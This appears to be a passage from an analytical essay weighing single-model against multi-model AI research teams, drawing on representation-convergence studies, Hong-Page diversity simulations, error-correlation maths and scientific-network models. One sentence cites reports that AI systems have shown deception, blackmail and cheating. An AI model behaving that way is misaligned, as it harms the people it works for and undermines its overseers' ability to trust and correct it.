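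Both sides can use these results. Evans and colleagues take them as evidence that strong reasoning is social even within one mind. They compare the output of today's reasoning models to a town hall transcript, because it is a single conversation without the hierarchy and specialisation of effective groups, and they want developers to add both. A defender of one strong model can answer that ordinary training produced this debate within a single model, and that more training may improve it. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

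Because all the voices come from the same weights, they may still share the blind spots that Singer and Garzino Demo warn about. Kim and colleagues measured how the voices differ in apparent personality and expertise, not in their errors. Countdown puzzles also need only arithmetic, so they don't test what happens when a model lacks a necessary fact.

### Convergence on one world

Good models may become alike because they are all getting the world right, in which case their similarity is a sign of success rather than the weakness that people who want many models see in it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

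A network represents each image or sentence as a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space. The numbers in two networks don't correspond, but researchers can check whether both networks put the same things close together. Huh and colleagues showed pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and gave the captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the nearest neighbours in each model's space and calculated what share the two lists had in common. Better language models matched vision models more closely, although the language models had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

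Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The similarity it assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ then approaches

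$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and one picture can have many captions, so the proof doesn't directly apply to real data.

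If the hypothesis is right, two excellent models will mostly agree, and further training would remove much of their remaining disagreement. Huh and colleagues did not present this as an argument against having many models, and the limits they list support having them. Sensors that capture different information may lead to different representations. Systems for narrow tasks, such as predicting protein structures, may not converge with other systems. Researchers also tend to build human-like systems, which could cause convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The measured agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

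Several groups re-examined the evidence in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models are no more alike. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, which raises chance similarity, and have more layers to compare, which makes it more likely that some pair will score highly by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of the overall arrangement of points, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but found little evidence that they are converging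 on the overall arrangement.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also questioned the use of nearest neighbours to compare models. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour to a picture of a car may be the only other car. With millions of items, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model may pick a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend when ranked by reasoning benchmarks.

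*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gave a more favourable result, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculated that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the result mostly repeats the earlier evidence. They also found that the correction for chance can remove a real trend when researchers compare only the best-matching layers. With fixed layers, the corrected scores for overall arrangement still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore consider convergence on the whole map an open question, and attribute at least part of the collapse in the larger collection to the finer scale of the comparison.

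Convergence among models would not show that they are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of models develop similar structure but calls the Platonic claim that this structure reflects reality "unmotivated". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Sutskever's explanation, that companies pretrain on the same data, would account for much of the similarity among language models without assuming that they are converging on reality.

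Most of this argument is about pictures and words, but most proposed AI teams consist of language models, so a less prominent result from Koepke and colleagues is more relevant to them. Six language models from different families, given descriptions of pictures, agreed almost perfectly on which items within a category were most alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision models and language models agreed less with each other. These results support Evans's view that real variety needs new kinds of data, and suggest that adding another ordinary language model changes little about how a team organises concepts. However, models that organise concepts alike can still reason differently and make different mistakes.

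### The value of predictability

Amodei writes that AI systems get "predictably better" at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. A developer can therefore estimate roughly what a larger model will achieve before paying for it. An untried architecture has no track record on which to base such an estimate. The record is also weaker for newer methods. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pretraining.

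Having one model also makes testing and repair easier. Researchers can spend years studying the same weights, and a correction to those weights reaches every instance that uses them. With ten models, they would have ten systems to study, plus 45 pairs that might interact badly. Patel compared this with hiring. An employer takes a risk on each new person, but can vet an AI model once and then use copies of it. People who build products on the model can also apply what they learn about its behavior in one project to the next.

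An employer learns less from vetting one instance than this suggests. Amodei also calls AI systems "unpredictable and difficult to control" and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that researchers have seen. The same model can behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem may not appear in testing. Average scores can rise smoothly despite all of this. Still, ten different models would presumably be harder to predict than one.

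Advocates of many models reply that whatever makes one model easy to correct also spreads its flaws. If a correction introduces a new error, every instance gets that error too. Evans and colleagues add that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They suggest, for example, that a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm.

A single model could in principle behave predictably and still produce surprising findings. A laboratory would want a model that always reports failed experiments and never invents data, and would be delighted if its hypotheses surprised everyone. Training a model to behave dependably may also make its ideas more conventional, as Wolf suspects of obedient assistants, but researchers would have to measure that separately.

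## What theorems and simulations show about diversity and ability

Singer and Garzino Demo base much of their case on formal results about groups of people. They argue that the results also apply to AI because the benefits of diversity come from the mathematical structure of hard problems, and "nothing in these mechanisms depends on specifically human features". But each result depends on assumptions about the agents and the problem, and teams of language models meet some of these assumptions better than others.

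### A search around a ring

The best-known result has the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 reasonably capable applicants and wants a team of 20. It could hire the 20 highest scorers or pick 20 at random. They look for conditions under which the random team does better.

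In their simulation, the problem is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible solution, with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent consists of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which are the lengths of the jumps it can make. The order of the numbers matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. Agent (1, 4, 11), standing at point 194, first checks point 195 and moves there if the value is higher. Either way, it next tries a jump of 4, then 11, then 1 again, and it stops when none of its jumps leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

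A group works as a relay. One agent searches until it gets stuck, the next agent continues from that point, and so on round the group until nobody can improve. A group can therefore stop only where every member is stuck. Hong and Page compared groups of the individually best agents with groups picked at random, averaging over 50 trials:

| Group size and longest jump | Best agents | Random agents |
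|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

In one typical run, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 alone and ten random agents averaged 85.6, yet the random group did better as a team because the best agents were too similar. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists the nine best agents on one ring, which together use only five of the twelve jump lengths. Agents this similar mostly get stuck in the same places. Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time, by about two points on average.

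### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It makes four main assumptions about a pool of agents:

- No agent ever finishes with a worse solution than it started with.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, another agent in the pool can make an improvement.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

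Agents are drawn from this pool at random, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, there are numbers $N_1$ and $N$ for which a random group of $N_1$ agents outperforms the best $N_1$ agents from a larger draw of $N$.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explained the proof with a die whose six faces stand for the six agents in a pool, where agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every agent, and a group with all six never gets stuck short of the best solution. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best agents gives fifty copies of agent 1, because agent 1 will have come up far more than fifty times. In this model, fifty copies get stuck wherever one copy would, so the group sometimes fails to find the best solution.

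Put this way, the theorem compares a group that contains everybody with a group that contains one agent fifty times. Thompson called the theorem trivial and found an error in it. The formal version of the third assumption requires only that some agent *moves* from each inferior solution. If two solutions have the same value, one agent can move the group from the first to the second and another can move it back, so the group never improves. Ruling out ties repairs the proof, and Grim and colleagues point out that Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book.

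Thompson's more serious objection is that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation. Any agent that reaches the second-highest point on the ring gets stuck there unless the highest point is within reach of a jump, which has a probability of about 1 per cent with jumps of up to 20. If it is out of reach, the theorem's third assumption is false. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but describe the theorem as a weak existence claim about very large numbers of agents, from which nobody can responsibly draw conclusions about a real team. Page's book had called the claim true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". That is a fair description of the repaired theorem, but the theorem is very little help in deciding whom to hire.

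Thompson also objected that an employer would need large numbers of clones of each applicant. This objection is much weaker for AI, because a developer can run fifty instances of the best model and does have to choose between those and a mixture of models.

However, the theorem also requires that extra copies of an agent add nothing, which fits AI badly. Hong and Page's agents are deterministic, but language models sample their tokens, so fifty runs of the same model can give fifty different results. The proof's comparison holds only for problems that the model fails however often it runs, because on any other problem fifty copies may well find a solution that one copy missed.

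### Diversity or randomness

Thompson also suggested that the random groups in the simulation may have done well because they were random rather than because they were diverse. Computer scientists have known for decades that adding randomness can make a search procedure more efficient. To test this explanation, Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

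*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer, 2019) defends the original interpretation. According to its abstract, the failure of Thompson's argument shows how to understand the value of diversity. Much depends on how diversity is measured. Hong and Page count two agents as completely different if their numbers disagree in every position. This includes (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6), even though they make the same three jumps. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many of the available jump lengths a group's members had between them. Groups they built without randomness to cover as many lengths as possible significantly outperformed random groups, which is good evidence against Thompson's explanation. The example of (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) also illustrates how a team of AI models could score well on some measure of difference and still try the same few approaches.

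Coverage makes the original result less surprising, though. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that a random group of ten agents has all twelve jump lengths in nearly half of cases. Ten agents with three jumps each make thirty draws from the twelve lengths, so they rarely miss more than a few. A group with all twelve tries every available jump, and choosing jumps more skillfully could not improve on that.

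### When expertise wins

On Hong and Page's ring, the value of each point is unrelated to the values of its neighbours, so there is no pattern for an expert to learn. Grim and colleagues found that the jump lengths that did best on one random ring were no more likely than others to do best on the next. They suggest calling the winners the luckiest agents rather than the ablest, because real expertise should carry over to similar problems. Someone who is an expert at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars, for example, should also be good at judging next year's.

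Grim and colleagues made the ring smoother so that expertise on one ring could carry over to others. They set random values only at some points, drew straight lines between them, and called the average distance between the set points the smoothing factor. As soon as they smoothed the ring, the same agents tended to do well on one ring after another. With a smoothing factor of 1, nearly all the top agents had a jump of 1, which lets an agent climb a slope step by step. On smoother rings, nearly all of them also had a jump of 12, the longest available, which can carry an agent across a valley.

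The random groups' advantage disappeared at a smoothing factor of 4. On smoother rings the groups of top agents did slightly better, scoring 0.760 to the random groups' 0.756 at a factor of 6. The result also depended on the longest jump agents could make. At a factor of 8, the top agents did better when the longest jump was 12, but the random groups did better when it was 24. As a very rough rule, random groups did better if the longest jump was at least three times the smoothing factor. Random agents were also favoured in larger groups, and top agents in smaller ones.

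Hong and Page had reported that it made little difference whether agents searched in turn or at the same time, but Grim and colleagues found that it made a large difference. In what they call a tournament, all the agents search from the same point at once, then all continue from the best result. This helped random groups a good deal, even on many of the smoother rings. Groups that combined top agents with random ones did better in many respects than groups of only one kind.

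Reijula and Kuorikoski gave expert agents something different to find by adding a hidden staircase of rising values to the random ring. Climbing it required the right combination of jumps. Groups of able agents generally won, most clearly when the group was small and the staircase needed few different jumps. With bigger groups and more complicated staircases, random groups had a slight advantage. They also tested an earlier model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and found no systematic difference between able and random groups.

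Leading AI models have expertise in Grim and colleagues' sense, since a model that does well on one set of coding or mathematics problems usually does well on the next. For work of that kind, the simulations favour teams of the best models, at least when the teams are small. Diverse teams have a better chance on problems where past success is a poor guide to future success, and some scientific discoveries may be like that. Singer and Garzino Demo write that Hong and Page "prove" that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems. That claim is stronger than the results support, and stronger than the 2019 paper, in which Singer and co-authors warned against using the theorem as a general argument against expertise.

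### Averages and correlated errors

When the task is to estimate a number, a group can average its members' guesses, and the relation between accuracy and diversity becomes exact. Call the true value $\theta$, the guesses $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and their average $c$. Each guess misses the truth by

$$s_i - \theta = (s_i - c) + (c - \theta)$$

Square both sides and average over all the guesses. The cross term is $2(c-\theta)$ times the average of $s_i - c$, and that average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves

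$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 = (c-\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$$

Rearranging gives the identity: the crowd's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the guesses, with everything measured in squares.

Suppose the ecologist asks three models how many hoverflies a trap will catch next week. They answer 80, 110 and 125, and the trap catches 100. The squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The average guess is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25, lower than that of any single model. The guesses differ from 105 by 25, 5 and 20, which gives a diversity of (625 + 25 + 400) / 3 = 350. Subtracting this diversity from the average squared error gives 375 − 350 = 25, the crowd's squared error.

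In *Making the Difference*, Page uses this logic to argue that diversity counts as much as accuracy in prediction. The two do count equally in the equation, but the equation holds for any set of guesses, so it can't show that adding diversity will help. If all three models had answered 105, the diversity would have been zero and the crowd's error would still have been 25. If they had answered 120, 125 and 130, the average individual error would have been about 642, and diversity would have removed only about 17 of it, because all three models erred in the same direction. Adding a wild guess increases the diversity, but it usually increases the average error too.

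The identity also compares the crowd with its average member, not its best one. If the answers had been 101, 110 and 140, their average of 117 would have been much worse than the best guess, 101. An ecologist who knew in advance which model was best would have done better to ask only that one.

How much an average improves with more models depends on their error correlation. Suppose that each of $N$ models is right on average, that its errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

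$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)$$

With $M$ fully independent models it would be $\sigma^2/M$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

$$M = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Ten models with an error correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent models. As $N$ grows, $M$ approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

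| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Finding out which row describes today's models requires measuring them. The formula assumes that the models are equally accurate and have no shared bias. The ecologist could not remove a shared bias by averaging more models.

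As a team grows, the variance of its average falls towards $r\sigma^2$, so a large mixed team of weaker models can beat many instances of the best model only if its $r\sigma^2$ is lower. Suppose the best model has an error variance of 100, and its instances' errors have a correlation of 0.8. However many instances the ecologist runs, the variance of their average will not fall below 80. A large mixed team of weaker models, with a variance of 120 each and a correlation of 0.6, can get close to 72 and do better. If the weaker models had a variance of 140 each, their limit would be 84 and they would do worse.

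Discovery often produces results that cannot be averaged, such as two proofs or two explanations for the missing insects. With a good verifier, only one of them needs to be correct. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Both are wrong on 13.6 per cent of questions, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. A verifier that always recognises the right answer would therefore raise the success rate from 80 to 86.4 per cent, even though the second model adds little to an average.

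### How communities divide their work

Other formal work is about how scientists choose what to work on. Kitcher's 1990 paper on the division of labour starts from a conflict between what is sensible for one scientist and what is good for the community. Suppose ten scientists can each use method A or method B. Exactly one method can work, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it is A. Anyone using the right method has an independent 50 per cent chance of solving the problem. If all ten sensibly choose A, the community succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If six use A and four use B, it succeeds about 97 per cent of the time.

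Kitcher suggested that ambition can bring this about. Suppose, in the same example, that those using the successful method share the credit equally. With all ten on A, each can expect 7 per cent of the credit, while someone who switches to B can expect 15 per cent. Scientists will keep switching, even if none of them believes in B, until seven use A and three use B. The community then succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. A developer could get the same division more directly by telling some instances of a single model to use B, although the benefit would be smaller if the model's instances tended to fail together.

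Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argued in 2009 for mixing styles of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Philosophy* describes their simulation, in which scientists explore a mostly flat landscape with two peaks. Each location is an approach to a research topic, and its height is the approach's scientific significance. "Followers" move towards the best nearby locations that others have explored, while "mavericks" avoid explored locations. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that a few mavericks helped many of the followers get unstuck, and they recommended combining many followers with a few mavericks.

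In 2015 Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found a mistake in the program. It used "greater than or equal to" where the followers' strategy called for "greater than", so followers could move back and forth forever between two equally good locations, often two worthless ones. With the mistake corrected, mavericks still helped the community, but only through their own discoveries. The critics argued that this simulation had not shown a division of labour to be valuable, though they did not deny that it can be.

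*Better than best* (Wu, 2024) reports simulations in which groups whose members copy a randomly chosen better solution, from those they know of, can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one. The variety here comes from the rule for copying, which a developer could give to instances of one model.

### Less communication

Singer and Garzino Demo's ulcer example comes from Kevin Zollman, whose simulations suggest that scientists can talk to each other too much. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used two economists' model in which scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is in fact better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, observes the results, shares them with certain colleagues and updates their beliefs using the rules of probability.

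Scientists learn only about the methods they use. If a new method happens to do badly in its first few trials and everyone hears about it, everyone drops it, and nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. When each scientist hears from only two neighbours, some of them miss the bad news and continue. In Zollman's simulations, the community arranged in a ring settled on the better method more often than the community in which everyone saw all the results, but it also took the longest to agree.

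The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a similar result for agents searching a landscape for its highest peak. When that peak was a narrow spike, hard to find by climbing, 50 agents in a ring, each connected to one neighbour on either side, found it in 66 per cent of runs. With two neighbours on either side, they found it in 50 per cent, and they found it least often when everyone was connected to everyone. On smooth landscapes, the agents found the peak with every network.

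Scientists with very firm initial opinions also keep rival hypotheses alive. But Zollman warned in 2010, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that combining firm opinions with limited communication makes diversity "too stable", and the community does worse than with either one alone. Singer and Garzino Demo recommend both separate clusters and agents that hold out for unlikely hypotheses, so a team built to their plan could have this problem.

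Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor then tested how far Zollman's result extends. Their paper, *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2017), found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when the community is small, each scientist gathers little data and the two methods are almost equally good. Otherwise, scientists do better to share their results. The difference between the methods matters because a smaller difference takes more data to detect. If one method works 50 per cent of the time and the other 60, about a hundred trials will usually reveal which is better. If the rates are 50 and 50.1 per cent, it takes about a million, and early results are nearly all noise.

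This suggests that AI agents should share everything when they can test ideas quickly and easily, for example by running a program thousands of times. Separate clusters make more sense when each test is a slow laboratory experiment with an ambiguous result.

Agents with different goals may also need to share more. The simulations discussed so far all assume that scientists would agree on an approach's value if they had the same evidence. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio 2025) drops this assumption. Its simulated scientists judge approaches by partly different standards, as climate scientists do when some want global averages and others want regional forecasts. These communities did best when everyone constantly reported every approach they had tried, including those they considered worthless, because one scientist's failure could be what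 another needed. Under certain conditions, moderately diverse communities did better than uniform ones. "Better" here means that scientists were more satisfied by their own standards, which is different from finding one correct theory. The result still bears on Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal to give AI agents partly conflicting objectives, because keeping such agents in separate clusters could waste much of the benefit.

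### What a team of AI models would need

For the Hong-Page result to apply to AI, the models must get stuck in different places. A developer could check this by running the best model many times on problems with known answers, then trying another model on the problems it keeps getting wrong. If the other model solves almost none of them, it adds little coverage, however different its architecture or writing style.

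The models must also be of roughly similar ability. In a typical run of Hong and Page's simulation, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about a team that combines one excellent model with nine poor ones, and the example with error variances shows how quickly weaker members' errors can cancel the benefit of their independence.

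Every agent on the ring sees the exact value of each point it visits, so the group never replaces a solution with a worse one. A team of language models can come close to this in mathematics, where a proof checker can examine each result. When the models have to judge one another's hypotheses by discussion, the theorem's first assumption no longer holds, and a persuasive mistake can lead the whole team to adopt a worse solution.

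The agents also need to understand each other's partial results. Hong and Page's agents all represent the ring in the same way and differ only in how they search it. Hong and Page note that people who represent a problem differently may have trouble understanding each other's solutions, and suggest that firms may want employees with similar representations and different search methods. For AI, this favours models that share a language and differ in how they tackle a problem. A model trained on radar echoes might contribute more new ideas, but other models would need some way to build on its findings.

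The results about communities require less diversity. Zollman's scientists all follow the same rules for updating their beliefs and differ only in their starting opinions and the evidence they see. Kitcher's scientists could be identical in everything except the method they work on. A developer could create both kinds of difference among instances of one model by giving them different evidence and different tasks. Using models with different weights would help such a community to the extent that it made the members' failures more independent.

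## Whether new knowledge requires leaving the training distribution

People who say that discoveries lie outside the training distribution may mean any of three things, and evidence about one can be useless for judging the others. Suppose nobody has yet published the true reason insects are disappearing from the ecologist's reserve.

The reason may combine familiar ideas in a new way. Mild winters might wake the insects early, just when farmers spray their fields. Even if no document in the training data contains this explanation, a model that has learned about both subjects could rate it as fairly likely and produce it within a few attempts. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* accepts that language models can make such connections and compares them to Claude Shannon's founding of information theory, which joined probability theory to electrical engineering.

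The right answer may instead be a *long shot*. The model has all the ideas it needs but gives that answer a very low probability, because most of its training text supports a different answer or because reaching the right one takes many unlikely steps. The model will find it with enough attempts, if something can recognise it among the failures.

There may instead be a *gap*, where the answer depends on a measurement or concept the model lacks. Perhaps the insects have changed their migration route, and only radar would reveal it. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could write down the correct route by luck. But it would also write down hundreds of incorrect ones, and without radar nobody could tell which to believe.

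Dieng's *AI for Scientific Discovery* makes a general case against staying close to the data. Training a model to give its data high probability pushes it towards the most common patterns, while a scientist is often looking for something rare. Dieng proposes making diversity part of the objective, and reports that this helped find stable gas-capturing materials that standard search methods had missed. Those materials were rare among trillions of candidates, and the search needed a computer to score them.

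It is hard to say how improbable a result is, because the relevant probability is that of the idea, added up over all the ways of wording it, and nobody can calculate that directly. The probability of a single wording is a poor guide, since even an ordinary passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about one in $10^{30}$. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a rough substitute, the share of four-token sequences in a text that never occur in a large public collection of training data. Most of the methods it tested for making models more creative produced more unusual text without consistently improving its quality on the most unusual tasks.

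However, counting sequences treats a paraphrase as new. For *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead searched the whole pretraining data of two families of small models for the passages closest in meaning to each output. Instruction tuning made the outputs less like the training data, even when only correct answers were counted. This is some evidence against the common assumption that post-training always makes a model's outputs more like its training data, though the largest model had only 1.7 billion weights.

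### The arithmetic of search

If independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a solution on each attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 30,000. A company that can run thousands of instances at once can make tens of thousands of attempts at many problems.

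Discoveries that take several steps are much harder. Suppose one takes ten steps, and the model gets each of them right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds one time in ten billion. If a developer can check only the finished result, the search will take about ten billion attempts. If a verifier can confirm each step before the model goes on to the next, each step takes about ten attempts and the whole discovery takes about a hundred. Checking at intervals gives something in between:

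| Steps between checks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 1 | 100 |

This is why so much depends on the verifier, and the table overstates what most real verifiers can do. Getting down to a hundred attempts requires a verifier that can recognise when a step is progress. A proof checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but infinitely many results are true, and most of them don't help prove the theorem. A person or model still has to judge which ones are worth building on.

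Verifiers also make mistakes, and when right answers are rare, even an accurate test can pass far more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose an ecologist has 10,000 candidate explanations, one of them right, and a test that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. About 101 explanations will pass, and 100 of them will be wrong.

The probability $p$ also depends on the model. An answer that is very unlikely from a model pretrained on general web text could be common from one pretrained on entomology. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 attempts equally between the model with a 1 in 10,000 chance and a second model. If the second model's chance is the same, nothing changes. If it is 1 in 100, success is almost certain. If it is zero, the overall chance drops from 63 to 39 per cent. When the developer doesn't know which is true, using a second model can be worthwhile even if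 it is worse on average. In this case, the claim about novelty lends some support to the claim about many models.

### Flight and quasicrystals

The best-known argument that models are bound by past data comes from Felin and Holweg, who give the example of a model that would have ruled out powered flight. By 1900 respected scientists, including Lord Kelvin, had dismissed flying machines, and most attempts to fly had failed. Felin and Holweg argue that people can reasonably believe something despite the existing evidence if they have a theory of how to produce new evidence. The Wright brothers, for example, divided flight into lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each problem.

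The example is less damaging than it looks, because forecasting whether something will happen is a different task from finding a way to do it. A model could give powered flight a tiny chance and still suggest a good wing design if a user asked for one. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an instance in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. When a user asked Anthropic's model Claude for the odds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05 per cent, even though it had already helped to find one.

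The record in 1900 was also more varied than the consensus, and included Otto Lilienthal's many successful glides and published tables of lift. The Wrights then built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings, which let them check one part of the problem separately. A model trained on the texts of 1900 might have proposed a wind tunnel, but could not have supplied the measurements. Flight therefore required both finding an unlikely solution, which checking in stages made feasible, and collecting data that the record lacked.

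*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* makes the argument with a discovery from crystallography. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that textbooks called impossible for crystals. His colleagues were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize in 2011. The paper argues that a statistical model would probably have rejected the pattern as an error because it contradicted everything in the training data.

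The theorem that ruled out this symmetry is still true, but it applies only to *periodic* crystals, whose pattern repeats at regular intervals. The mistake was to assume that all crystals are periodic. Mathematicians had already described patterns that have fivefold symmetry and never repeat, such as Roger Penrose's tilings of the 1970s. A model could therefore have had the concept it needed, but before 1982 it would have lacked the observation. After that, it would have needed some reason to trust the observation over the textbooks, and many human experts trusted the textbooks.

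A related complaint, that journals seldom publish failures, has better evidence behind it. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine learning model on unpublished records of failed chemical reactions. The model then chose conditions for making one kind of new compound better than experienced chemists did. The failures contained useful information that no amount of training on published papers would have supplied. In a 2025 study by Ding and Li, language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis.

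As Singer and Garzino Demo warn, self-criticism will not fill such a gap. Other additions to a model may not help much either. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites an experiment in which the choice of base model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding system of tools and agents for only 1.5 per cent. But the remedy is to collect the missing failures, which any model could then train on.

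### Novelty from familiar material

Even new combinations don't come automatically to models. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, designed tasks small enough to know exactly what a model had seen. One is modelled on the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Inventing it requires thinking of the punchline first, then choosing a question whose two subjects, shoes and spies, both connect to it.

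In the corresponding task, a hidden network links each of several parents to a set of children. The model trains on sequences that name two children of one parent and then the parent, and must then produce new sequences of this kind. The score is the proportion of its outputs that are valid, different from one another and missing from the training data. Because the parent comes last, a good model must in effect choose it before writing anything. In other tasks, the model has to produce triangles in a network, or lists of links that form a circle when put in the right order.

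Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction did worse on these tasks than models trained to predict many tokens together, and they repeated their training examples more often. Nagarajan and colleagues think a model learns little about planning ahead from next-token training, because the parent is easy to predict once both children have appeared in the text.

They also tried a different source of randomness, which they call seed-conditioning. Each training example begins with a string of random characters, and the user supplies a new random string when asking for an output. This produced varied and original answers even when the model always chose the most probable next token, and it sometimes worked better than raising the temperature. A random choice at the start can commit the model to one plan, whereas temperature adds a little randomness at every token.

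These tasks are tiny and artificial, and every valid answer belongs to the same distribution as the training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately leave out what the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called transformative creativity, which changes the rules instead of finding something new within them. But the training method changed how many new results a model could produce from the same data. Developers who want differing models might therefore get useful differences from training methods alone.

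### Training that moves the distribution

Game-playing programs showed years ago that a system can go far beyond its original data if it can generate more. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and from them it estimated the chance that a human would play its move 37 at about one in 10,000, which makes the move a long shot in the sense of the arithmetic above. It chose the move anyway because its search through possible continuations indicated that the move was strong.

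AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and trained on the results. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many standard opening sequences, then gave some up for variations that people had not played. AlphaZero did the same for chess. Researchers later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were rare in human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that used them.

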